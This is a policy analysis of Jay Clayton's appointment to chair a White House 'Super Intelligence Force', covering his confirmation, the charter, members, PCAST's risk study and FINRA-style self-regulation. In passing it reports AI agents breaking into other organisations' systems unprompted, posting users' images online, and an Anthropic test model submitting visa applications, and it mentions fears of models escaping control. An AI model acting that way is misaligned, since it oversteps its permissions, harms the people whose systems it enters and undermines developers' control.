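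Senators from both parties welcomed the nomination. John Thune, the Republican leader, said Clayton had a reputation as "an incredibly competent manager". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him "very qualified". In the House, Jim Himes credited Clayton with "independence of mind and respect for the law" at the SEC (Office of Representative Jim Himes, *Himes Statement on Nomination of Jay Clayton as DNI*, 2026).

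This goodwill faded over the next seven weeks. Trump postponed the committee's 17 June hearing until he had secured approval for Clayton's successor in Manhattan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton testifies before Senate panel in DNI confirmation hearing* (2026). Jalonick's *Jay Clayton testifies in confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 15 July, Clayton stressed his experience in government and national security, which set him apart from Pulte. Democrats pressed him on who had won the 2020 election, and The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026) called his answers "muddled".

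The committee approved Clayton 9 to 8, and the full Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 28 July. Both votes followed party lines, as The Record reported in *DNI nominee Clayton wins Senate panel's approval* (2026) and *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026). The Senate had confirmed him as SEC chairman 61 to 37 in 2017.

### What Clayton told the Senate about AI

Clayton did not mention AI in his opening statement, but senators asked about it. He called it "a game changer" for intelligence work, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus*. He then said he expected the intelligence agencies to see AI as both an opportunity and a threat, as Treasury Secretary Bessent did, and that with anything like that "you better get your arms around it".

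Clayton recalled cases of people trying to divert restricted computer chips to China, and said intelligence agencies should work closely with the departments responsible for trade and technology. In his written answers, he promised to help prevent adversaries from using advanced AI models to undermine American security. He also agreed to have the agencies watch for foreign propaganda against building data centres, although he said he did not know whether they had any reporting on the subject.

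In these exchanges, Clayton treated AI as something that people use, steal or smuggle. He did not discuss models that break into other organisations' systems on their own, the problem that dominated September. The omission is understandable, because Anthropic disclosed its first three cases 15 days after the hearing, but his testimony gives little idea of how he would approach the problem.

Clayton also told senators that national security and economic security were "synonymous". A DNI who holds this view can take an interest in almost any large industry. This supports the argument for giving him responsibility for AI policy, but it also worries people who want intelligence officials to stick to intelligence.

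### From 29 September to 4 October

By 19 September, Trump had said that he would create an "AI Force" and name a new czar. At first he described the Force as a new government agency. On 29 September he told reporters outside the White House that he wanted to choose the czar within three or four days. When Axios asked whom he wanted, he replied, "I have somebody in mind."

The reporter then prompted him about Clayton, who had attended the lunch with the executives and was standing nearby. "He's right here. That's a good idea," Trump said (Curi, 2026, *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*). It is unclear from the exchange whether Trump already had Clayton in mind or was agreeing to a suggestion.

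Shortly after the lunch, Clayton gave CNBC an interview in which he sounded as if he wanted the job. He called super intelligence "a national security issue" and said the executives at the White House recognised it as one. He also rejected a pause in American development.

On the evening of 1 October, CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that Clayton was the likely choice and that officials were discussing whether he should remain DNI. Political Wire's *Trump Likely to Pick Jay Clayton for AI Czar* (2026) relayed the story by 9.19 p.m. The next day, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) reported that he would probably hold both titles and that an announcement could come within hours. A White House official told Lotz and Curi that any reporting before Trump spoke was "baseless speculation". Trump confirmed the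 reports on Sunday 4 October.

Axios named no other candidate in either of its articles, so it is hard to tell whether Clayton beat a rival or was the first acceptable person Trump considered. CBS reported that Trump's officials discussed whether Clayton should stay on as head of the intelligence agencies. They would have had no reason to discuss this if Trump had mainly wanted the person in that post to run AI policy. It seems more likely that Trump chose Clayton before deciding whether he would hold both jobs.

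### Stated and inferred reasons

Trump said little about why he chose Clayton. On 29 September he called him "a good man". In the parts of the announcement that Fortune and Duster quote, he described the Force's purpose but not why Clayton was suited to chair it. He praised Clayton most fully in June, when he wrote that few people in the legal world were as respected, but he was then explaining why he had chosen him as an intelligence chief.

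The reporters Lotz and Curi wrote that Trump had been warming to Clayton, who as DNI had shown that he took the security threats from AI seriously, but they quote no official who gave this as the reason. Although Trump had spent part of September calling fears of AI a hoax, the threats Clayton talked about were foreign governments and smugglers, which Trump also accepts as dangers. Clayton also opposed a pause. Trump could therefore appoint someone who took the risks seriously without conceding anything to Amodei.

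Trump may also have chosen Clayton for his experience at the SEC, although he did not give this as a reason. Clayton had worked with controls and audits like those in the Accord, as a regulator and as a director. In a written answer about elections, he had told senators that his views came from experience with "controls, cybersecurity, and audit systems". The Force's early work also suited a lawyer. Two weeks after the announcement, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

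Clayton's standing in the Senate probably mattered less, because the chairman of a White House task force needs no confirmation. Trump still wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which in practice would take some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Warner and Himes had both known Clayton for years. But no Democrat had voted to confirm Clayton in July, so personal respect for him was unlikely to win Democratic senators over on AI.

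Choosing Clayton also had practical advantages. He was not subject to the limit on working days that had ended Sacks's time as czar, and as a member of the Cabinet he could deal with Bessent as an equal, which Cairncross could not. But Clayton still had no authority over other departments, so his influence would depend on support from Trump and Wiles.

### Technical knowledge

The simplest objection to Clayton is that he is not a technologist. His supporters can point to his engineering degree and his work in cybersecurity law. At the hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said Clayton had gained experience with cyber threats and the spread of AI among America's adversaries.

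These replies help only a little. Clayton was a law firm partner by 2001, so his engineering degree is almost no evidence that he understands modern AI. Lawyers who specialise in cybersecurity mostly advise companies on their legal duties and on what to do after a breach. That experience is useful if the government wants developers to report breaches, but it does not prepare anyone to judge whether a model's safeguards work.

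A chairman can rely on experts, as Clayton did at the SEC, where he made decisions about trading systems and accounting without having built or audited them himself. For that to work with AI, the government needs its own specialists, and the chairman has to know when to doubt what companies tell him. The troubles at CAISI and CISA that summer made it doubtful that the government had those specialists. Clayton would therefore have to get much of his technical information from the AI companies themselves, and he would be less able than an engineer to notice what they had left out.

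### Two jobs at once

Clayton had been DNI for two months when Trump gave him a second job. At his hearing, he had compared ODNI to a company's board of directors, saying it should set priorities and settle disputes but leave daily work to the agencies, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the office to stay "fairly lean" and to pull back from operations, because "it's difficult to be both operations and oversight".

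Clayton's description of the DNI as mainly a coordinator supports choosing him. If the description is accurate, he may have time to coordinate another subject for a few months, and the Force had only 120 days to produce its report. Trump had a similar plan for the office. In June an official told Axios that Trump wanted Pulte to wind down ODNI as far as possible and leave Clayton a smaller organisation to coordinate the other agencies.

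But a board can be small because managers below it run the company. In intelligence, the CIA, the NSA and the other agencies do the equivalent work. AI policy has no such agency, and responsibility for it was split among half a dozen offices that had quarrelled all summer. Someone would have to draft proposals and chase departments for replies, and a chairman with another full-time job would have to leave most of that to others.

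ODNI also had fewer people to lend him. By August 2025 it had lost nearly 30 per cent of its workforce, more than 500 employees, and Gabbard planned further cuts. She merged two of the office's centres, one for cyber threats and one for weapons proliferation and biosecurity, into other units, although AI was raising the risks in both fields. Pulte reportedly dismissed dozens more officers. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Clayton to restore the centres, he promised only to assess whether they needed more resources or coordination.

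### An intelligence chief and civilian policy

A more fundamental objection is that the head of the intelligence agencies should not steer policy on a mostly civilian technology. Many questions about AI concern jobs, children, consumers and competition, and intelligence officers have no special knowledge of these subjects. Officials who see an industry mainly as a security matter may neglect these questions or keep too much of the discussion secret. Companies may also hesitate to give information about their customers or their mistakes to the head of the intelligence agencies. OpenAI and others had already asked for a civilian agency to do the government's evaluations.

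Trump partly answered this by including the heads of the FTC and the civilian personnel office in the Force and by instructing it to consult consumers and religious organisations. Clayton also has no power as DNI to regulate companies, so putting him in charge does not place AI under the control of the intelligence agencies. The dangers that prompted the White House to act that year, chiefly hacking and competition with China, fall well within his field, and the June memorandum had already given his office a leading role in tracking foreign AI.

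The worry about his advice is harder to answer. The DNI is supposed to give the president intelligence that is "timely, objective, and independent", a standard Clayton quoted to the Senate. As head of the Force he also recommends policy, and an official who does both may be tempted to read the evidence as supporting the policy. This is most likely to happen with China. Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown is that Chinese companies would catch up, and the DNI oversees the agencies that estimate how far behind they are. If those estimates cast doubt on Trump's argument, Clayton would have to say so while leading a task force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

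Opinions differ on how independent Clayton would be. Himes, who had worked with him at the SEC, expected independence. Two advocacy groups, neither writing about AI, had opposed his nomination as DNI because they considered him too loyal to Trump. Demand Progress' *Warner and Himes Gush Over Trump's Epstein Hatchet Man Jay Clayton* (2026) objected that he had carried out Trump's directive to investigate Jeffrey Epstein's ties to Democrats. Free Press' *Trump Nominee Jay Clayton's Refusal to Respond Honestly to Senators Is Disqualifying* (2026) called him a "Trump loyalist" and a danger to civil liberties.

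Clayton's written answer to Senator Michael Bennet bears more directly on the job. Bennet asked whether he would correct the record if a senior official made claims about foreign interference in elections that the intelligence did not support. Clayton promised to give the agencies' assessments to the president, policymakers, military commanders and Congress, but did not promise to correct anyone in public. If he treats AI the same way, he may tell Trump privately that a risk is real while Trump continues to dismiss it in public. A private warning could be enough to change policy, since Trump makes the decisions, but outsiders would struggle to know whether Clayton had given one.

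Gold reported on 19 October that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, and her profile includes a description of him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". The Force had first met only four days earlier, so these judgements were based largely on his reputation.

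## The announcement of 4 October, the members and the charter

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October. The Wall Street Journal had published most of the details the day before, in an interview with Clayton and an account of the Force's charter, which sets out its duties. Trump's post was mainly about keeping America ahead in AI, while the charter deals more with risks, the reporting of security incidents and what the government should do when AI causes harm.

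### Trump's post and Clayton's interview

In his post, Trump gave the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. He wrote that it would build on the White House Accord, and promised that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he did not explain what powers it would have or what it would do.

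In September Trump had described the Force as a new government agency. Only Congress can give an agency the power to make rules for companies, and in March the White House had asked Congress not to create a rulemaking body for AI. A task force was much easier to set up, because a president can tell officials who already work for him to meet and write a report.

Clayton told the Journal that the Force should keep the United States ahead in advanced AI while protecting Americans. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because falling behind would increase the danger from known and unknown adversaries. This is a reasonable argument about hostile governments, since a country with the best models can find the flaws in its own computer systems before an enemy does. But it is a poor answer to the incidents of that summer, in which the danger came from American companies' own models, because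 developers in a hurry have less time to check what their models are doing.

He also expected oversight of AI to develop through discussion, as it had in other industries. His example was the risk models that financial firms had created in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. A bank uses such a model to estimate how much it could lose, and its regulators use the estimate to judge whether it has enough capital to survive the loss. The comparison works in one respect, because AI developers, like banks, know their own systems better than any official does. But financial regulators can reject a bank's calculations and penalise the bank, while the Force had no comparable power over AI developers. Even with those powers, regulators oversaw many banks whose models badly underestimated their losses before the 2008 financial crisis.

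### Members and reporting line

*Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (Reuters, 2026) and *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) both repeated the Journal's list of who would take part.

| Role in the Force | Person | Position outside the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton | DNI; oversees the intelligence agencies but cannot regulate companies |
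| Vice chair | Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman; can investigate companies and take them to court |
| Vice chair | Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief; directs military research and engineering |
| Vice chair | Scott Kupor | OPM director; manages the civilian federal workforce |
| Member | JD Vance | Vice President |
| Member | Pete Hegseth | Defense Secretary; controls military purchasing |
| Member | Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary; runs the clearinghouse for software flaws |
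| Member | Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff |
| Outside adviser | David Sacks | Former AI czar; co-chair of PCAST |
| Outside adviser | Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State |

Clayton defended the choice of leaders by citing their "diverse skill sets". Each vice chair brings something he lacks. Ferguson can sue companies, Michael runs technical research, and Kupor can help the government hire people who understand frontier models. On 15 October the Force gave each vice chair a committee to lead.

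Neither list includes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Both lists may be incomplete, since Reuters wrote only that the members "will include" the four people it named. If Lutnick has no seat, the omission is odd, because his department contains CAISI and imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, the government's toughest action against an AI company.

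With Bessent, Hegseth and Vance on it, the Force has more weight than Sacks had as a part-time adviser. Their membership also limits Clayton, who cannot give orders to any of them. Bessent had spent the summer in a dispute with the National Cyber Director over who should lead on AI security, and a new committee does not settle such disputes unless someone can decide when members disagree.

That person is probably Wiles. The Force reports to her and to Trump, but the Journal also listed her as a member. She can therefore hear disagreements early and settle them before they reach the president. But she will also have helped to produce the report she receives, so she is poorly placed to review it independently.

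The Journal described Sacks as an adviser from outside government, but Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, counted him as part of the Force. A member may have a say in policy decisions as well as argue for a policy. Sacks's status could also affect whether the Force must hold its meetings in public.

### The duties in the charter

Under the charter, the Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. The law defines AI so broadly that the Force will have to leave out most of the subject. An advantage of covering both risks and opportunities in one report is that officials must consider a safeguard's drawbacks as well as the harm it would prevent. But combining them also makes it easier to excuse a serious danger by pointing to an economic benefit, especially in a task force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

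The report must also determine what the federal government is responsible for, as Ruberry explained. This is the most open question in the charter. The Force could conclude that the government should leave safety to the companies, or that Congress should create a regulator. It could also decide how to divide the work among the half-dozen offices that had competed over AI that summer. A report that assigned AI safety to the federal government would support the administration's campaign against state AI laws, but it would also make it harder to justify having no federal safety rules to replace them.

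The Force is also to review how the government currently learns of breaches, hacks and similar security incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", meaning powers that agencies already have. The June documents had left a gap in this area, and OpenAI's late disclosure of the Australian intrusion had shown the problem with letting companies decide when to report such incidents.

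The review will not close the gap by itself, because studying reporting arrangements does not oblige anyone to report. Much also depends on what counts as an incident. "Breaches" and "hacks" suggest an intruder attacking a company, but in the summer's worst cases the intruder was the company's own model. The Journal's description also covers "other incidents", which could include such cases.

The charter, as quoted by Riley, then requires the Force to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society". The most natural reading of an "SI-enabled" threat is a person using AI to do harm, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Clayton had talked about AI in the same way at his confirmation hearing. The phrase fits OpenAI's agents less well, since no one had told them to attack Hugging Face, but it is vague enough to include them. The Force would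 have to stretch it to plan for the most extreme danger, that AI could kill humans. Reuters reported that some researchers had recently warned that people building AI believe this could happen within a decade.

If a model disables a water plant, the government needs to know who will restore the supply and who will contact the developer. A plan for responding to such incidents is useful whatever one thinks about regulation, which may be why an administration opposed to new rules could accept one. Unlike a plan for prevention, it does not make the developer test its model more carefully beforehand.

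### Overregulation and regulatory capture

The Force must make these plans while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) treated this as the main news in Clayton's interview. The reported text gives no test for how much regulation is too much. The clause is therefore likely to work as a presumption against any new rule, and officials who want one would have to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

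Regulatory capture is the bending of rules to serve the companies they are meant to govern. Large companies can press for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or persuade officials to keep the rules weak. The charter's concern with innovation and competition suggests that the worry is expensive rules.

Weak rules seem to be the greater danger for the Force itself. It builds on an Accord that relies on developers to check themselves. It has also asked PCAST to study AI risk, and two of that panel's members, Zuckerberg and Huang, signed the Accord. This doesn't prove that the companies will get the policy they want, but they will be close to every stage of the work. A ban on capture will do little unless someone outside the industry can check what they contribute.

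### What the charter leaves out

The reported clauses do not provide for licences, compulsory testing before release or binding safety standards. They also do not address the pace of development, which Amodei wanted to slow, or cooperation with other countries, which Altman had asked for. Trump had rejected the most important kind of cooperation on 29 September, when he said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

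Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the industry to write the missing standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will implicitly allow the six companies in the Accord to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Force would offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed further powers to supervise the new body.

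His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw as SEC chair. Nguyen attributes its legitimacy to its thousands of members and to a board whose public-interest directors can stop a few firms from taking control. A body run by six AI companies would have neither, so he recommends adding members from government laboratories, public interest groups and industries that use AI, such as finance and health care.

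Broader membership would help, but FINRA's authority also depends on the law. Most stockbrokers who deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC reviews its rules. An AI company could refuse to join a voluntary body or leave after an unfavourable decision. The companies would also risk more antitrust suits like the one in September. Government guidance might reassure them, but only Congress could give them a dependable exemption from antitrust law.

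Nguyen saw the Accord's encouragement of such meetings as a concession. Earlier in September, Trump had said of the AI industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." That position changed only in part, since on 16 October Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, as Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reported.

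### Whether the Force has powers of its own

As Clayton's remark also indicates, the Force can recommend action and coordinate agencies, but enforcement belongs to the FTC and the Justice Department. Congress has given the Force no power to fine a company, demand its records or stop it from releasing a model. Trump cannot create such powers in a charter, only direct his officials to use those Congress has already given them.

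Trump set up an earlier group, the White House Task Force on AI Education, in April 2025 and made the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy its chair, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025). He created that group by executive order, but news reports on the Super Intelligence Force mention only a social media post and a charter. An order would have made little difference to the Force's power over companies, because it could not have supplied new regulatory authority, but it would have made the Force more transparent. The government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, where anyone can check a task force's members and duties, while most reporting on the Force's charter goes back to one newspaper.

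The Force's leaders sounded like regulators despite its lack of formal power. In mid-October they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stan reported. The Force has no rules of its own, so to act against a company that ignored this warning, the government would need to find a law that the company had violated and an agency entitled to enforce it.

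The warning may still be enough to make a company cooperate, whether or not the Force could punish it, because the group includes the FTC chairman and the Defense Secretary. Some existing powers are also severe, as Anthropic had learned from the export controls in June, even though the phrase "existing authorities" can sound like a promise of restraint.

The weakness of this approach is that Congress wrote these laws for other purposes. An export control can keep a model away from foreigners, but it is a clumsy way to deal with an American company that was slow to report a breach. Developers also find it hard to predict which law an agency will use or what conduct will prompt the agency to act. A narrow statute on reporting could limit the government's discretion and make its actions easier for companies to predict.

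Clayton told the Journal that the Force would review current law and explore what steps Congress might take, The News International reported. The charter's limit to existing powers appears in the part about responding to incidents, so the Force could still recommend a new law elsewhere in its report.

### The deadline

The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter. The later date has better support, since Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the adoption of the charter started the period, and Stan gave the same account. By that count, the Force had used 51 days by 5 December and had 69 left.

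The Journal reported that date as the deadline for the report, but Reuters wrote that the White House's summary of the first meeting described the Force itself as established for 120 days. If both are right, the Force will expire just as the report is due. Trump could extend it or give its remaining duties to another office. Otherwise its recommendations will go to agencies that no longer have a common committee, and the working group on the Accord may end with the Force.

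The Force has a third less time than the six months Trump's officials took to produce the AI Action Plan in 2025, and that plan left many difficult questions about safety unanswered. The Force's chairman and vice chairs also all run large organisations or departments. A short deadline can still be useful if it makes officials concentrate on a few decisions, such as when companies must report a breach. It is less suitable for working out how the government should supervise a technology that changes every few months.

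The new Congress meets in early January, so any proposal for legislation would reach it within about six weeks of its opening. But the Force reports to Trump and Wiles, and the reported terms of the charter do not require them to publish all or even part of its report.

### The groups the Force must consult

In his announcement, Trump instructed the Force to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. Fortune and other outlets repeated the list, but none quoted a reason for it.

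AI companies have most of the information, including the developer records the government needs to learn why an agent entered someone else's network. The Accord also depends on these companies to carry out its promises. Infrastructure providers, such as power companies and hospitals, are among the most likely victims of an attack, a risk Vance had warned about in the spring. These providers also have to repair their systems when a model finds a flaw, so they can tell officials how much notice they need.

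Consumers suffer different harms. The ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents had posted online had no say in how the company tested or supervised its models. Consumers also want different things. The subscribers who sued in September objected to slower development, while a family worried about a child's use of chatbots may want stricter controls. Officials who meet one consumer group should not assume it represents all consumers.

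Public interest groups can raise problems that neither the companies nor the intelligence agencies would put first. Nguyen expects that companies left to themselves would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical fields, and whether people can control it. He thinks civil society groups would pay more attention to leaks of sensitive personal information. He suggests that the groups choose a technology policy organisation to represent them and press companies to test for the harms they consider worst, such as dangers to children and violations of privacy by AI agents. Such groups might be wary of Clayton, as two of them had opposed his nomination as DNI.

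Religious organisations are the least expected entry on the list. They have no special knowledge of cyberattacks, which were the government's most pressing concern. They may have more to contribute on family life, work and what people should leave to machines, concerns that few others represent in a group led by security officials and regulators. Politics could also explain their inclusion. Conservative Christians are an important part of Trump's support, and he would have reason to show them that he was not listening only to technology executives.

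The Force's early contacts favoured AI companies. Clayton said after the first meeting that its plan would ensure "that we're in dialogue with the frontier labs". The White House announcement that Gold reported also put frontier developers first among those the Force would engage. By early December the Force did not appear to have named any consumer or religious group it had met, or invited written comments from the public. It may have held private meetings, but outsiders could not tell who attended or what they asked for.

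The Force probably does not have to open its meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise the president to announce their meetings, let the public attend and make their papers available. But the Act exempts committees made up entirely of regular federal officials, and everyone the Journal listed except Sacks and Rice is such an official. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. The exemption should therefore apply if Sacks and Rice only advise. It might not apply if Ruberry was right to count Sacks as part of the Force and Sacks has a vote. PCAST consists largely of outsiders and comes under the Act, so the public may learn more about its study of AI risk than about the Force's discussions.

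The White House had taken public comments for the 2025 Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee. An open call lets people take part whom the White House would not have thought to invite, and published comments let everyone see what companies requested, though officials may have changed nothing in response. Private meetings are faster and may encourage a company to be frank about its mistakes, which matters for a group that wants to hear about security breaches.

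Nguyen's proposal for the industry body would give consultation much more weight than Trump's instruction does. If the body's members rejected advice from public interest groups, the groups could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer chosen by the Force. The Force could satisfy Trump's instruction by meeting each group once and ignoring what they said.

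## The first meeting on 15 October and the work it assigned

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October. Its members adopted the charter and divided up the work, and Clayton described the arrangements on CNBC the next morning. Reuters reported the tasks, using his remarks and the White House's summary of the meeting.

| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Putting the Accord into practice | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
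| Study of AI risk | David Sacks, co-chair of PCAST |
| Reporting and response, including early warnings from developers | Emil Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson |
| Effects on jobs and the economy | No committee; findings go to the Labor Department |

Nine days earlier, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) had described two camps within the Force. Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worried that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition. Sacks now leads the study of how dangerous AI is, and Michael designs the system for reporting incidents to the government, while Bessent and Wiles lead none of the tasks. This gives the opponents of regulation strong influence over the evidence. But Wiles receives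 the final report, and Trump would find a warning from Sacks harder to dismiss than one from Amodei.

### The study of AI risk

The Force commissioned a report from PCAST on three areas of risk, which Gold listed on the evening of the meeting.

**Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** Clayton told CNBC that AI magnifies existing risks in the digital systems behind public services, defence and communications, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure*. A hospital running old software was vulnerable before Mythos, but a capable model shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit that software. PCAST therefore has to compare how quickly a model can turn a flaw into a working attack with how quickly the hospital can install a fix. The June order offers trusted partners early access to new models, which helps a large bank more than a small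 water company with no security staff.

**Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The risk depends on how much a model adds to what a person could already do with published papers and ordinary laboratory skills. Safeguards inside the model matter most if attackers mainly lack knowledge, but if they mainly lack materials, the government may achieve more by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. The benchmark in the June order measures only skill at cyberattacks, so PCAST could also advise on whether officials need a similar test for biology.

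Model control is the technical question of whether a developer can keep a model within its instructions and notice when it goes beyond them. Accountability concerns who must answer for the result. According to Stan, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An official who receives such an application needs to know whom to contact, and a court needs to know who should pay if a model causes damage.

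In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing for four dangers, and these areas match three of them. The fourth, the use of AI to speed up AI research, has no separate heading. PCAST could cover it under model control, and Amodei's September forecast is a good reason to do so.

Reuters gives no delivery date for the study. The Force's own report is due by 12 February, so PCAST has less than four months to finish the study if it is to influence that report. Because PCAST has no laboratory, it will probably have to rely on evidence that companies and government testers have already collected.

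### PCAST's independence

PCAST, which Sacks and Kratsios co-chair, includes Huang, Zuckerberg, Andreessen, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. Huang, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive signed the Accord. Oracle rents data centres to AI developers, AMD sells them chips and Andreessen's firm invests in them. Kupor was a managing partner at that firm before he joined the government.

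These interests matter more for some questions than others. The members' businesses are targets for hacking, so they have reasons to want an accurate account of the danger. The conflict is sharpest over accountability. If PCAST concluded that developers should pay for damage their agents cause, some of its own members would be among those paying. These members also compete with or sell to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the most serious known incidents. TweakTown names nobody from either company on the council, and a finding against the two could help their rivals.

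Sacks took Mythos seriously in April but dismissed the wider alarm in September as a possible "psyop". He seems open to evidence about cyberattacks but much less open to warnings about models that escape human control, so his leadership is most likely to affect the conclusions of the third part of the study.

The case for using such people is that few others know enough. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in July that the ability to test frontier models properly was scarce and increasingly concentrated in private companies. A panel of professors would have to ask those companies for much of its information, while Zuckerberg can order his own staff to provide it. A warning from people who profit from AI's growth would also be unusually persuasive.

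These are good reasons for taking evidence from executives, but weaker ones for letting them write the conclusions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers PCAST, requires a council's membership to be fairly balanced and its advice to be free of inappropriate influence from special interests. Courts have disagreed over whether anyone can enforce those requirements. PCAST could still make its study more credible by asking scientists with no financial stake to review it and by publishing their objections.

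### The working group on the Accord

Clayton told CNBC that the Force had set out "a protocol and a path" for implementing the Accord. Cairncross, his partner in this work, had spent the summer in a dispute with Bessent and was not on the published list of the Force's members. In the working group, Cairncross has a defined task and a chairman of Cabinet rank.

One of the working group's tasks is to check whether each company has hired an outside evaluator and formed a board committee. The Accord also leaves important terms undefined, so the group could propose what makes an evaluator independent, what the evaluator must examine and which failures must be reported to the board. It cannot compel the companies to accept common definitions, but if they did, outsiders could compare the companies with one another.

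Kupor and other officials think the Accord may have more force than it appears to. According to Curi, they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Once an auditor has told directors in writing that a safeguard is failing, the company cannot safely assure investors that it works. If it does, investors who lose money may sue, and the SEC may bring a fraud case.

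Securities law gives companies a real incentive to be honest with investors about weak safeguards, but it seldom punishes them for having weak safeguards, so it protects other people only indirectly. A hospital whose network is damaged by an AI agent, for example, usually owns no shares in the developer. A company can also avoid making false statements by saying little, especially if its shares are not publicly traded and it has fewer disclosure duties. Fear of lawsuits might even lead it to choose an auditor who puts less in writing.

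### Self-regulation on the model of FINRA

The working group could also be the starting point for the industry body that Vinh Nguyen expects Clayton to permit. On 14 July, before the Force was created, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell a model in the United States. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with Bessent's involvement.

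FINRA requires a brokerage firm to supervise its brokers. If a broker trades in a customer's account without permission, FINRA can investigate whether the firm failed to supervise the broker. The summer's intrusions resemble this case, with a developer in place of the firm and an AI agent in place of the broker.

| Function | Stockbrokers | AI body formed by agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | FINRA drafts them; the SEC invites public comment and must approve most of them | The member companies agree on them |
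| Inspecting | FINRA can demand a firm's records and punish a refusal | Inspectors see what each company has agreed to show them |
| Punishing | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel; the SEC and then the courts hear appeals | The body can expel a company, which may go on selling its models |
| Supervising the body | The SEC inspects FINRA and can also prosecute civil cases itself | No agency has this duty |

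Companies could add penalties to the contract that created the body and agree to pay them, but the developer most in need of discipline would have the most reason not to sign. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally loses its business with the public. Only a law could threaten a comparable loss for an AI company that had never joined.

If the body became powerful without such a law, its members could face antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for a Texas securities dealer after the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to his firms without giving him a hearing. No agency had the power to review the exchange's decision, and the court held that the antitrust laws applied to it. Six AI companies that shut out a seventh on safety grounds could face the same argument.

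Even a statute would need to name a government agency that could overrule the AI body. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot use such power without government supervision.

No agency is an obvious choice to supervise the industry's self-regulator. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator but has little experience of testing models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has that experience. According to Curi, the department had managed voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House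 office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the centre supervised the self-regulator under the same arrangement, a company that lost a decision could try to reverse it by lobbying the White House.

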